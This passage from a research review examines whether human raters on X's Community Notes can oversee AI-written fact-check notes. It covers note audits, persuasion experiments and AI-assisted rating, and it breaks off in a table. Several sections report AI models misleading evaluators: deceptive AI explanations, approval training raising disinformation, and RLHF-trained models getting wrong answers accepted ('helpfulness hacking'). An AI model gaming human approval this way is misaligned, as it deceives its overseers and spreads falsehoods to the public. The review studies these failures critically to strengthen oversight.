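The decline is harder to attribute to AI, because the programme was already losing writers. Indicator found that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025, when AI wrote only a small share of notes. The number writing in Japanese, however, grew by 8%. Newcomers were also leaving sooner. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. X's chatbot, Grok,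 may also be drawing people away, and Indicator warned that it could make the whole programme redundant.

If people keep writing notes because they see their own displayed, AI could discourage them by taking most of the places under posts. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested that motive by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above the display threshold of 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold should be similar in quality, so any difference in what the writers did next would probably come from the display itself. An earlier analysis reported by Indicator found a small positive effect, but the updated study, with 134,525 first notes, finds no clear effect. People may therefore keep writing even if fewer of their notes appear, though newcomers' reactions to one note are weak evidence of how veterans would react to AI taking over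 their subject.

The loss of writers would matter for oversight because people on X earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes well. The R Street Institute considers this the only meaningful reward for rating. If writing comes to seem pointless, people have less reason to rate. The institute's count of ratings ends in March 2026, before most of the growth in AI writing, so it could not show such an effect.

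### What a saved rating achieves

If volunteers can supply only about five million ratings a month, using fewer of them on notes with little chance of being displayed lets the public see more corrections. It may also keep volunteers interested. Miller and colleagues suggest that people find it satisfying to rate a note that is later displayed, though they do not test whether these people continue rating for longer.

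Another way to save ratings is to reuse approved notes. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received Helpful notes on X and found that 140 of them also appeared on Bluesky. In many cases the note already existed when the Bluesky post went up. Their automated system matched notes to posts, and 72.6% of its matches were correct. When a note approved by one panel contains a mistake, reuse spreads that mistake to every post that carries the note.

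All these savings raise the number of displayed notes per rating, which is a poor measure of how well people are supervising AI. If every rater approved every note without checking it, AI writers would need only about ten ratings from a balanced panel per displayed note, instead of 304. A million ratings would then yield 100,000 displayed notes instead of 3,290.

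## Whether notes rated helpful are accurate

Once someone outside the panel has established which notes are true, researchers can count how often raters approved a false note or kept an accurate one from the public. They have checked human-written health notes this way, but nobody has yet published such a check of AI-written notes that reached Helpful status.

### Vaccine notes in 2023

A team at the University of California San Diego published the best-known audit, which covers notes about COVID-19 vaccines, in *JAMA* in 2024. The team started with 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 657 addressed COVID-19 vaccination, according to PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X*. They then drew a random sample of 205. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports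 that the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist.

In a sample of Community Notes on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation, 97% were judged entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. Given the sample size, the true share of entirely accurate notes is probably between 94% and 99%. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources, 44% moderately credible ones and 7% sources of low credibility.

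This is a good result for Community Notes, but it doesn't show how much the raters contributed. If the volunteers who wrote about vaccines were careful and used good sources, the notes that raters turned down may have been nearly as accurate as the ones they approved. In that case, a panel that voted at random would also have produced a figure close to 97%. The subject may also have helped, because scientists had studied vaccine safety at length by 2023. Around half of the sampled notes dealt with side effects, so writers had plenty of solid evidence to cite.

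### Health notes checked against their own sources

In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined both notes that raters had approved and notes they had rejected. They collected 30,791 English-language health notes written up to 4 August 2025, about a month before X admitted its first AI writer. Only 3,713 had a verdict, with 2,971 rated Helpful and 742 Not Helpful. The researchers kept the 634 rejected notes whose links were still usable and sampled an equal number of approved ones, for a total of 1,268.

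Each note went through three checks in order, and a note that failed one check went no further:

1. For relevance, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided whether at least one cited source helped a reader evaluate the post.
2. For correctness, GPT-4.1 decided whether the note distorted any of its sources.
3. For helpfulness, a smaller model called HealthJudge, which Wu and colleagues had trained on raters' past verdicts, decided whether the note gave readers useful context.

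Converted from percentages into numbers of notes, the results are:

| Outcome | Notes with Helpful status | Notes with Not Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on relevance | 68 (11%) | 181 (29%) |
| Failed on correctness | 89 (14%) | 172 (27%) |
| Failed on helpfulness | 13 (2%) | 246 (39%) |
| Passed all three | 464 (73%) | 35 (6%) |

About a quarter of the approved notes failed when checked against their sources. Two human experts reviewed the 89 notes that had failed on correctness and sorted them by cause. In some, the cited source did not support the claim. In others, the writer had distorted or selectively reported what the source said, or had drawn a broader conclusion than the evidence allowed.

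A note can be true even if its source doesn't support it, so this figure doesn't mean that a quarter of approved health notes are false. One approved note answered a post which said that, according to the American Heart Association, 90% of vaccinated people now had an irreversible heart condition. The note linked to a page from the association about heart disease in general, with nothing on COVID-19 vaccines. The link was useless as evidence, but a note that denied the claim would still have been true. Organisations rarely publish denials of statements falsely attributed to them, so a writer refuting an invented quotation often has no exact source to cite.

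The *JAMA* reviewers judged whether a note was accurate, while Wu and colleagues asked whether a reader could have confirmed it from its links. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap between 97% in the *JAMA* audit and roughly 75% in Wu and colleagues' study. Accuracy matters more for the public, but the links matter a great deal for oversight, because a rater without medical training has little else to go on. Raters who approved a note that could not be confirmed from its links either knew the answer already, found it elsewhere or did not check.

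### What the raters' verdicts were worth

Wu and colleagues emphasise the approved notes that failed, but their figures also show that 75% of approved notes passed both source checks, compared with 44% of rejected ones. Raters' verdicts were therefore informative about sourcing, which suggests that raters responded to the evidence or to something correlated with it.

The 44% means that raters voted down 281 notes that cited relevant sources and represented them faithfully. Some of those rejections were surely reasonable, since a writer can cite a good source and still be answering a joke or an opinion. R Street's study traces a similar complaint, that AI notes are unnecessary, to how AI writers choose posts, which leads them to correct posts that make no factual claim. But some of the 281 were presumably accurate corrections that readers could have used, and the count doesn't separate these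 from the pointless ones.

Wu and colleagues put the disagreement about rejected notes at only 5.5%, the share that passed all three checks. That figure is hard to treat as an independent test, because HealthJudge learned from raters' verdicts. When it threw out 246 of the 281 notes, it was largely repeating what raters had already decided. Its training and test data also came from the same 3,713 notes, and by the paper's counts at least 434 of the 634 rejected notes must have been in the training set, along with raters' verdicts on them. Wu and colleagues say that no labels leaked into the evaluation. That may be true of the notes that language models wrote in their experiment, but it can't be true of the human-written ones.

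### A judge that read one passage per source

The two source checks aren't circular in this way, but they have other problems. A program cut each cited page into overlapping passages of 512 tokens, perhaps 400 words, and gave GPT-4.1 only the passage that most resembled the post. Fact-checking articles often restate a false claim at length before refuting it, so the closest match could easily be the restatement. If the refutation fell outside that passage, GPT-4.1 might rate the source as not supporting the note.

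A note passed on relevance if at least one of its sources was useful, but failed on correctness if it distorted any of them. Approved notes averaged 2.1 links and rejected notes 1.4, so approved notes had more chances both to pass on relevance and to fail on correctness.

The judge could also have been too lenient, since a note might misrepresent its source in a way that was visible only from a part of the page the judge never saw. The effect on the total is uncertain, but for notes by people who had read the whole page, the judge seems more likely to have been too harsh than too lenient.

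Three graduate students reviewed 200 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all 100 on relevance and 99 of the 100 on correctness. They saw the same short passages as the judge, along with its verdict and reasoning, and decided whether the reasoning was acceptable. This tests only whether GPT-4.1's reasoning made sense given those passages. The students couldn't see whether a sentence elsewhere on the page supported the claim, and people tend to go along with a plausible explanation they have just read. Wu and colleagues reasonably call the exercise a sanity check.

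The two experts' review of the 89 errors is only limited evidence that the judge was right, because they assigned a cause to every one. They were probably explaining the judge's verdicts rather than deciding independently whether each note was wrong, although it is possible that the judge made no mistakes in these 89 difficult cases. A stronger test would give reviewers the notes and the full sources without the model's verdicts.

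### Whether raters mistake fluency for accuracy

Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent style over factual rigour, but the study doesn't establish this, because nobody measured how fluent the notes were. If they are right, it would be a problem for human oversight of language models, which write fluently whether or not they have the facts right. The term "helpfulness hacking" refers to the same worry.

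Notes with poor sources could have been approved for several other reasons, all of which would produce the same table. Raters may have recognised the post as nonsense and welcomed any correction. They may have checked the note against the post but not thought to check it against the link. Or they may have trusted the contents of a link because it led to a respectable organisation, which is a failure to check but has nothing to do with style.

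The existing data could help test whether fluent writing fooled the raters. In the sample, 157 approved notes and 353 rejected notes failed a source check. If fluency fooled the raters, the approved ones should read noticeably better than the rejected ones. That difference would only be suggestive, because better writers might also choose more obviously false posts to write notes on. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to change a note's polish while keeping its claims and links fixed, as some experiments on persuasion do with other kinds of text.

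### What researchers have checked about AI notes

Wu and colleagues also had fifteen language models write notes on the same posts. When OpenAI's o3 used the human writer's links, 88% of its notes on posts with an approved human note passed both source checks, compared with 75% of the human notes. When o3 found its own sources, the figure rose to 94%. Grok 4, from the company that runs X, scored 93%. Much smaller models did worse than people. Ministral-8B, searching with the help of another small model, scored 53%.

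The comparison favours the models, though. They were told to write each note using only the short passages that the judge later checked it against, while the human writers had the whole page and whatever else they knew. A volunteer's note based on the end of an article could fail the check, even if the article supported it, because the judge's 400 words left that part out. The 13-point gap on identical links is therefore partly a result of the design, and the study doesn't show how much of the gap the design explains.

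People also preferred the models' notes when they didn't know who had written them. Three annotators compared 100 pairs and chose o3's note over the human one in 87. They considered accuracy, relevance, specificity, neutrality and helpfulness together, so they could have chosen a clearer but less accurate note.

Later work on health notes has the same limits. *Better with Experience* (2026), on AI agents that learn from their earlier attempts, uses the same three judges. *GitSearch* (2026), on AI notes written with the help of targeted searches, instead uses a judge that compares each AI note with a human note that raters approved and rewards the AI for stating the same facts. This is a sensible way to measure whether a system can match good volunteers, but if the approved note contains an error, an AI note scores well for repeating it and loses points for correcting it.

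Wu and colleagues' experiment can show that some models can write well-supported notes, but not how many false notes X's raters rate helpful, because those raters never voted on the experiment's notes.

In X's own evaluation, Miller and colleagues report note statuses, ratings, views and speed, but no separate check of whether the approved AI notes are true. When they describe Community Notes as accurate, they cite the *JAMA* audit, which covered notes that people wrote about a single subject almost two years before X accepted AI writers.

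The 97% figure for vaccine notes may not apply to approved AI notes, whose accuracy could be higher or much lower. AI notes now cover far more than vaccines, and the Community Writer's filters probably change how many false notes reach the panel.

An audit would not be technically difficult or especially large. If 97% of approved human notes and 94% of approved AI notes were accurate, reviewers would need to check about 750 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced that many Helpful notes in about six days. At twenty minutes per note, checking all 1,500 would take 500 hours. Starting with the approved notes from Li and Bakker's field trial would take less work, but that audit could reliably detect only a larger gap, such as 97% against 90%.

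### False drafts from AI writers

Without an audit, most of the evidence comes from individual cases. A single well-documented case can prove that a type of error happens, but it can't reliably show how often, because cases come to light for reasons unrelated to their frequency. Journalists write about mistakes that are absurd or that a senator repeats. Case reports are most likely to miss the error that matters most for oversight, a false note that raters approved and readers believed, because approval tends to end the argument and journalists are then much less likely to hear about the note.

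Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism looked for errors in notes from the eight AI accounts active in autumn 2025. According to CJR, which published the analysis, many notes were inaccurate or left out crucial context. One placed an incident with immigration officers in September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another called Donald Trump a private citizen, but raters voted down both.

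The panel succeeded in these cases, but they were easy. The models had apparently relied on training data from before Trump's second term, and anyone who follows the news would spot the errors without opening a link. These cases provide little evidence of how raters respond to a mistake that takes work to find.

The AI draft that wrongly dated MSNBC's video of the October 2025 "No Kings" protest to 2017 was closer to that kind. The account that wrote it, Zesty Walnut Grackle, made this basic error despite its record of approval from raters. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the account published 1,143 notes between the start of September and mid-November, and that 174 of them gained Helpful status. The contributor with the next most Helpful notes was a human with 105.

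Raters never approved that note, so the programme did not fail by its own standard, but the false claim still spread through screenshots. A screenshot shows a note's text in an official-looking frame, and people who see it elsewhere may not realise that the note was only proposed. Sofia Rubinson, the NewsGuard editor who first covered the case, could not remember an earlier case in which a screenshot of an unrated note had spread a falsehood.

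Showing a draft note to raters on X is already a form of publication, because the raters are hundreds of thousands of anonymous volunteers. Each additional false draft adds to the risk that false claims spread, even if the raters reject every one. Most discussions of human oversight assume instead that a rejected output goes no further than its reviewers.

### Accurate corrections that raters did not approve

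The dispute about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 is unusually useful for checking the raters, because public records settled the facts within days. According to a rumour, a late update had added 24,000 votes, none of them for the conservative challenger, Spencer Pratt. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces the rumour to a screenshot taken between two updates to the Associated Press's automated feed. The first update loaded new totals for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, and the second, a minute later, loaded them for the group that included Pratt. Over the two updates together, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or the third main candidate, Nithya Raman (9,521).

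DiResta downloaded X's public data on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, those posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page, and eight argued that it was true. AI accounts wrote 13 of the notes without human help. None of the 60 notes reached Helpful status.

X's Collaborative Notes tool, in which an AI drafts notes and contributors revise them, also made a mistake at first. On the post that started the rumour, it proposed a note confirming that the results showed a batch in which Pratt had gained no votes. According to DiResta, the AI had verified the screenshot but hadn't checked the claim itself. News sites had displayed those numbers for a minute. The tool later corrected its note, and raters approved none of the erroneous versions.

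The raters in Los Angeles approved no false notes because they approved no notes at all. They would get a perfect score on a measure that counted only approved false notes, even though their verdicts showed only faint signs of distinguishing accurate notes from false ones. They gave Not Helpful status to at least one note that cited Grok as its evidence, and nearly all of the accurate notes ended in deadlock.

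NoteTracker, a dashboard at Toronto Metropolitan University, distinguishes notes with few ratings from notes that divided their raters. It classed almost all of the notes as having no consensus. DiResta concludes that when one political side is committed to a false claim, its raters can block the correction, because the bridging algorithm requires agreement.

A partisan veto may be only part of the explanation. The screenshot was genuine, so some raters may have sincerely thought that a note calling the claim false contradicted what they could see. If so, notes that explained the sixty-second delay might have been rated more helpful than notes that gave only the final count. DiResta doesn't break down the ratings by rater factor or type of explanation, but X publishes the data needed to do so.

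DiResta has come to a similar view from running her own AI note writer for the midterm elections. She approves each draft herself, but warns that accurate, neutrally worded notes may still never appear. A full list of her bot's notes and their statuses would be more informative than any single example, because it would show how often raters approve AI notes that an expert has vouched for, at least on one contentious subject.

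The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports NewsGuard's finding that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false midterm claims NewsGuard examined. But a post can lack a note because nobody wrote one, because too few people rated it, or because the raters disagreed. NewsGuard's percentage doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't measure how often the raters failed.

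Researchers could get closer to an error rate by collecting every note about one claim with a settled answer, as DiResta did. Some events would supply much larger samples than Los Angeles. Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* found 358 relevant notes from three days in December, after a conspiracy theory spread about a man in the news following an attack. Sorting such notes into true and false and looking up their statuses would give both error rates for that story. Repeating this for a few dozen randomly chosen claims, with AI and human notes counted separately, would show how often each kind of error happens.

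## Experiments on persuasion and on training for human approval

False notes could get past honest raters even if nobody builds an AI writer to deceive them. Rewarding the writer for approval might be enough. This is the helpfulness hacking that Li and colleagues warned about, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. Ratings are an imperfect measure of accuracy, so some false notes get good ratings and some accurate ones get poor ratings.
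2. A system rewarded for ratings comes to favour whatever raises them.
3. Checking a source can take a rater several minutes, while tone, confidence and the presence of a link are visible at once. Some of what raises ratings will therefore be polish or selective evidence.

The size of the effect depends on whether it is easier for the writer to be accurate or to seem accurate. If an official statistics page refutes a post, the accurate note is probably also the most convincing one, so training for approval would make notes more accurate. If no such page exists, a confident guess may win more approval than an honest note about what is uncertain. Controlled experiments can help because researchers usually know the right answer in advance.

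### Arguments for false answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran a quiz with 1,242 online participants. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either a person paid for persuading them successfully or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

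| Persuader | Quiz takers' accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy more than the paid persuaders did when arguing for the correct answer, and lowered it more when arguing for a wrong one. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, quiz takers chose the wrong answer 35% of the time when the model argued for it, compared with 28% for the human persuaders in the first study. But overall, DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive than people.

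The rules banned web searches, so quiz takers could check Claude's arguments only against what they already knew. Raters on X can open the link, so how well the quiz results apply to them depends on how often they do.

Quiz takers also grew more resistant as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point per question, mainly because people stopped following its arguments for wrong answers. Raters might learn to distrust a careless AI writer in the same way, but Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A writer whose notes are mostly accurate would give raters much less reason for suspicion. Raters also seldom find out whether a note they approved was true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students who got no feedback did not change how much they relied on an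 AI's advice.

An earlier experiment used texts much more like Community Notes. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 Americans to rate headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw a verdict from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and could revise their rating. Some also saw an explanation of a sentence or two. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also reduced belief in true headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did. The AI note that wrongly dated the Boston protest video was this kind of error, a short, confident explanation of why something true was false.

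Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The rating scale may partly explain this, because someone who correctly rates a false headline 2 can move only one point towards "definitely false" but three points the other way.

Some readers noticed bad reasoning, and they believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no less susceptible to deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading one. The explanations had no links, so the experiment could not test whether a source would have helped.

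### What readers do with sources

Requiring a source protects against false notes only if raters notice when the source doesn't support the note, and the audit of health notes gave reason to doubt that they do.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI search tools' answers to their own question. People tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a subset of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with approval almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in the model of people's preferences. This is only a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

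*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports results that look more encouraging. Human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations from more varied sources. They were also about 10 percentage points less likely to choose an answer if the citations in its text didn't match its reference list. But a reader can spot that mismatch without opening any source. Both sets of results would make sense if readers check the answer itself but rarely open the sources it cites.

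A good explanation may discourage people from checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could click on a box to read the evidence. They used the evidence in every condition, but less often when the AI also gave a written explanation, and they returned to it when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. A Community Note is a written explanation, so if raters behave the same way, they will check the clumsy notes and trust the fluent ones. They may also check less often than the people in the study did, because opening a web page takes more effort than clicking on a box.

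*Truth with a Twist* (2026) counted persuasion techniques in Community Notes and found that notes with more of them got higher average ratings. The researchers had expected raters to penalise such techniques. However, enthusiastic raters from one political side could have produced the result, and the Community Notes bridging algorithm would discount some of their approval.

### What selection for approval does to accuracy

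*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a model that predicts ratings well can still be a bad target for optimisation. Developers test a reward model on ordinary examples, but optimisation then searches for unusual ones that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. The simulated jury behind Supernotes, for instance, predicted ratings of existing notes well, but it may be less accurate on the one draft in a hundred that it scores highest.

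Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection on real people. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that were trying to change their minds. In one condition, a reward model predicted how persuasive each of at least twelve possible replies would be, and the system sent the best one. In another, the researchers trained models to imitate conversations that had already persuaded people. For two open-weight Llama models, the results were:

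| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The Community Writer chooses among drafts in a similar way but has only three per model. Accuracy fell modestly in the experiment, with about two extra inaccurate claims per hundred. Selection also helped the leading commercial models less, raising their persuasive effect by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

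The models became more persuasive largely by packing conversations with factual claims, and they made more mistakes when they did so. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Instructing a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so falsehood itself didn't seem to help. The errors were probably a by-product of making more claims, and a 280-character limit leaves little room for extra claims.

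Readers may value facts without being able to check them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory less after talking with an AI mostly attributed the change to its facts, evidence and logic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

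Other researchers have trained models directly on approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write competing social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty characters, who judged the posts without seeing the article, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning posts. When the training also used the audience's comments, the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. The well-known figure of a 188.6% increase in disinformation comes from Qwen alone. El and Zou tested only sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time.

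These results suggest that training on approval can reduce accuracy but doesn't always do so. The evidence on imitation is also more mixed than the hopeful result in the table above suggests, because Qwen's disinformation rate rose to 4.0% even when El and Zou trained it only to imitate winning posts. The Llama models in the British experiments may have become more accurate because some of the conversations they copied came from stronger models.

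### A disputed result about human evaluators

The study that most directly measured evaluators' mistakes is Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. The readers judged answers from before and after the model's training on human feedback, without knowing which was which. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made the readers much more likely to accept wrong answers:

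| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming (ten students, ten minutes each) | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained model's answers, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

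Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an answer only for how convincing its argument sounded, not for being correct. The model in training was usually given too little of the story to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer observed reward rising while accuracy fell.

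They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the test with human evaluators. The missing text can't be the whole explanation, because the newer model showed no such loss of accuracy even when they cut the story short again. Still, the original figures are weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, and better evidence of what can happen when the writer lacks the facts and the reward is calculated without them.

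That makes the critique useful for judging AI note writers. The simulated jury in Supernotes never saw the linked page either. If developers trained a writer on such a jury's predictions, the reward would have much the same fault that Chandna and colleagues found. The Community Writer's Helpfulness Rejector is better because it can open sources. For RLCF, it would matter a great deal whether the reward model reads the evidence, but even a model that did would learn from the verdicts of raters who may not have read it.

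### From long conversations to short notes

Most of these experiments give AI more room to persuade than X does. In the British experiments of 2025, some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were more persuasive than the messages, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about seven points on a hundred-point scale. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's field trial averaged only 36 words.

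In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested length more directly. AI models argued about British policy issues against several groups of human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and its replies averaged 294 words while theirs averaged 54. The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and made it wait as long as a person would need to type. This cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it no longer beat debaters who had received extra coaching.

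AI may still have an advantage in short texts, because those debaters are a very high standard. After coaching, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online participants in an earlier experiment in the series. The restricted AI matched the debaters, so it was probably about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person. Most volunteers who write notes are presumably closer to the ordinary participants than to world-champion debaters. However, these conversations ran to about six exchanges, while a note is a single message.

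Raters also do a different task from the participants in most of these studies, who said what they believed after hearing an argument. Raters decide whether a note deserves to appear, and many have read hundreds of notes. They can also see competing notes, including some that defend the post, while participants in the experiments usually heard only one side. These differences should make raters harder to fool. But the quiz takers had money at stake, whereas raters lose nothing by approving a false note.

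### Whether opposed raters protect against persuasion

X also relies on a panel instead of a single reader. In the worked example of the bridging formula, a note needs approval from about 66% of a balanced panel to reach a helpfulness score of 0.40. Claude persuaded quiz takers to choose a wrong answer about 45% of the time. If each of 50 raters independently had a 45% chance of approving a false note, at least 66% of them would approve it about 0.2% of the time.

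Raters on a panel all read the same text, so their mistakes are not independent. Suppose a note passes if two-thirds of the raters approve it, and that half of all false notes persuade 80% of raters while the other half persuade 10%. The average is 45%, but nearly all the notes in the more persuasive half would pass. A writer that selects for approval would also learn to produce more of them. How many false notes can persuade two-thirds of the raters therefore matters more than how persuasive false notes are on average.

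Requiring support from both political sides removes some of these notes. If a slanted phrase gains ten points of approval on one side and loses ten on the other, the average stays the same, so the writer gains nothing by using it. Opponents also have a reason to look for mistakes in a note that hurts their side, and may open a link that supporters would trust without checking.

The protection is weaker than the phrase "people who usually disagree" suggests. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, with half the raters at +0.5 and half at −0.5, the formula gives these results:

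| Approval on one side | Approval on the other | Helpfulness score | Note factor | Meets the display rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| 70% | 70% | 0.43 | 0 | Yes |
| 80% | 60% | 0.43 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 90% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 100% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.63 | No |

In the fourth row, most raters on one side reject the note, but it still passes. X's additional rules may stop some notes like this, but the basic formula does not require a majority on each side.

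The first two rows matter more for helpfulness hacking. If polish raises approval from 60% to 70% on both sides, the note goes from hidden to displayed without becoming more accurate. The algorithm would not discount this gain, because people on both sides share it. A calm tone, a precise date and a link to Reuters could all have this effect.

The experiments suggest that such broad appeal is common. In the 2026 British experiments, AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined. In Li and Bakker's field trial, the appeal of AI writing was less even and hardly extended to right-leaning raters.

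Raters with opposing views help most against a false note that favors one side, and least against a plausible error that neither side has a reason to doubt.

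## Experiments on raters who get help from AI

Adding volunteers does little to catch an error that raters on both sides overlook, such as a link that doesn't support the note, but better checking tools might do more. In their 2025 proposal, Li and colleagues suggested that AI could audit a note's claims, so that raters wouldn't have to rely on how persuasive the note sounds. They noted that this tool could make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the note, and suggested, as one remedy, letting two AIs debate the note with the rater as judge.

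The risk of shared mistakes has grown since then, because the Community Writer now runs its drafts through several AI filters. Any false note that reaches the raters has already passed those filters, so an assistant built on the same model would probably approve it too. Raters might mistake that approval for independent confirmation.

### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Jain and colleagues measure under-reliance (ignoring good advice from an AI) and over-reliance (accepting bad advice) by sorting test questions according to whether the AI's verdict was correct. Under-reliance is how often people with AI help answer wrongly when the AI was right. Over-reliance is how much worse they do than people without help when the AI was wrong.

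The first measure compares people with a perfect score, so every form of help shows some under-reliance. The second compares them with unaided people, who also make mistakes. Someone who agrees with a wrong AI verdict might have given the same answer without help, so agreement alone doesn't show over-reliance.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini to check facts. Given a sentence, the model lists the factual claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It makes 50 attempts at every sentence. Its answer is the most common verdict among the properly formatted attempts, and its confidence is the share of those attempts that agree with the answer.

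On the 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, this AI matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual participants. A majority vote of the participants did better than individuals but still worse than the AI. (Jain and colleagues give 80.6% for this vote in their main text and 84.7% in an appendix.)

People did have an advantage on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right about 60.5% of them, and the majority of participants about 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and used the human majority on these 280. In a later experiment, participants also saw evidence that the AI had found. Converted into numbers of mistakes, the results are:

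| Who decides | Accuracy | Mistakes in 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with doubtful cases sent to people | 89.3% | 205 |
| AI, with doubtful cases sent to people who see AI-found evidence | 91.3% | 167 |

Sending doubtful cases to people worked significantly better than using the AI alone, and showing those people evidence led to a further significant improvement. But Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

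The method also left people no way to correct about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes, because the AI's confidence on those sentences was above the cut-off. Even perfect human answers on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### Nine forms of help

To find out which kind of help worked best, Jain and colleagues split a pool of online participants into ten groups. One group worked without AI help, and the others each received a different form:

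- One group saw only the AI's search queries and results.
- Another also saw the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence, from the overall verdict alone to everything at once. Whenever the reasoning appeared, so did the evidence.
- The last group saw a debate, made up of one full analysis arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

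All of them could do their own online research. Jain and colleagues compared the groups on the 280 doubtful sentences, where the AI was a poor guide. Only search results with quotations improved average accuracy significantly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped a great deal when the AI was right but did damage when it was wrong:

| Help shown | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
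|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
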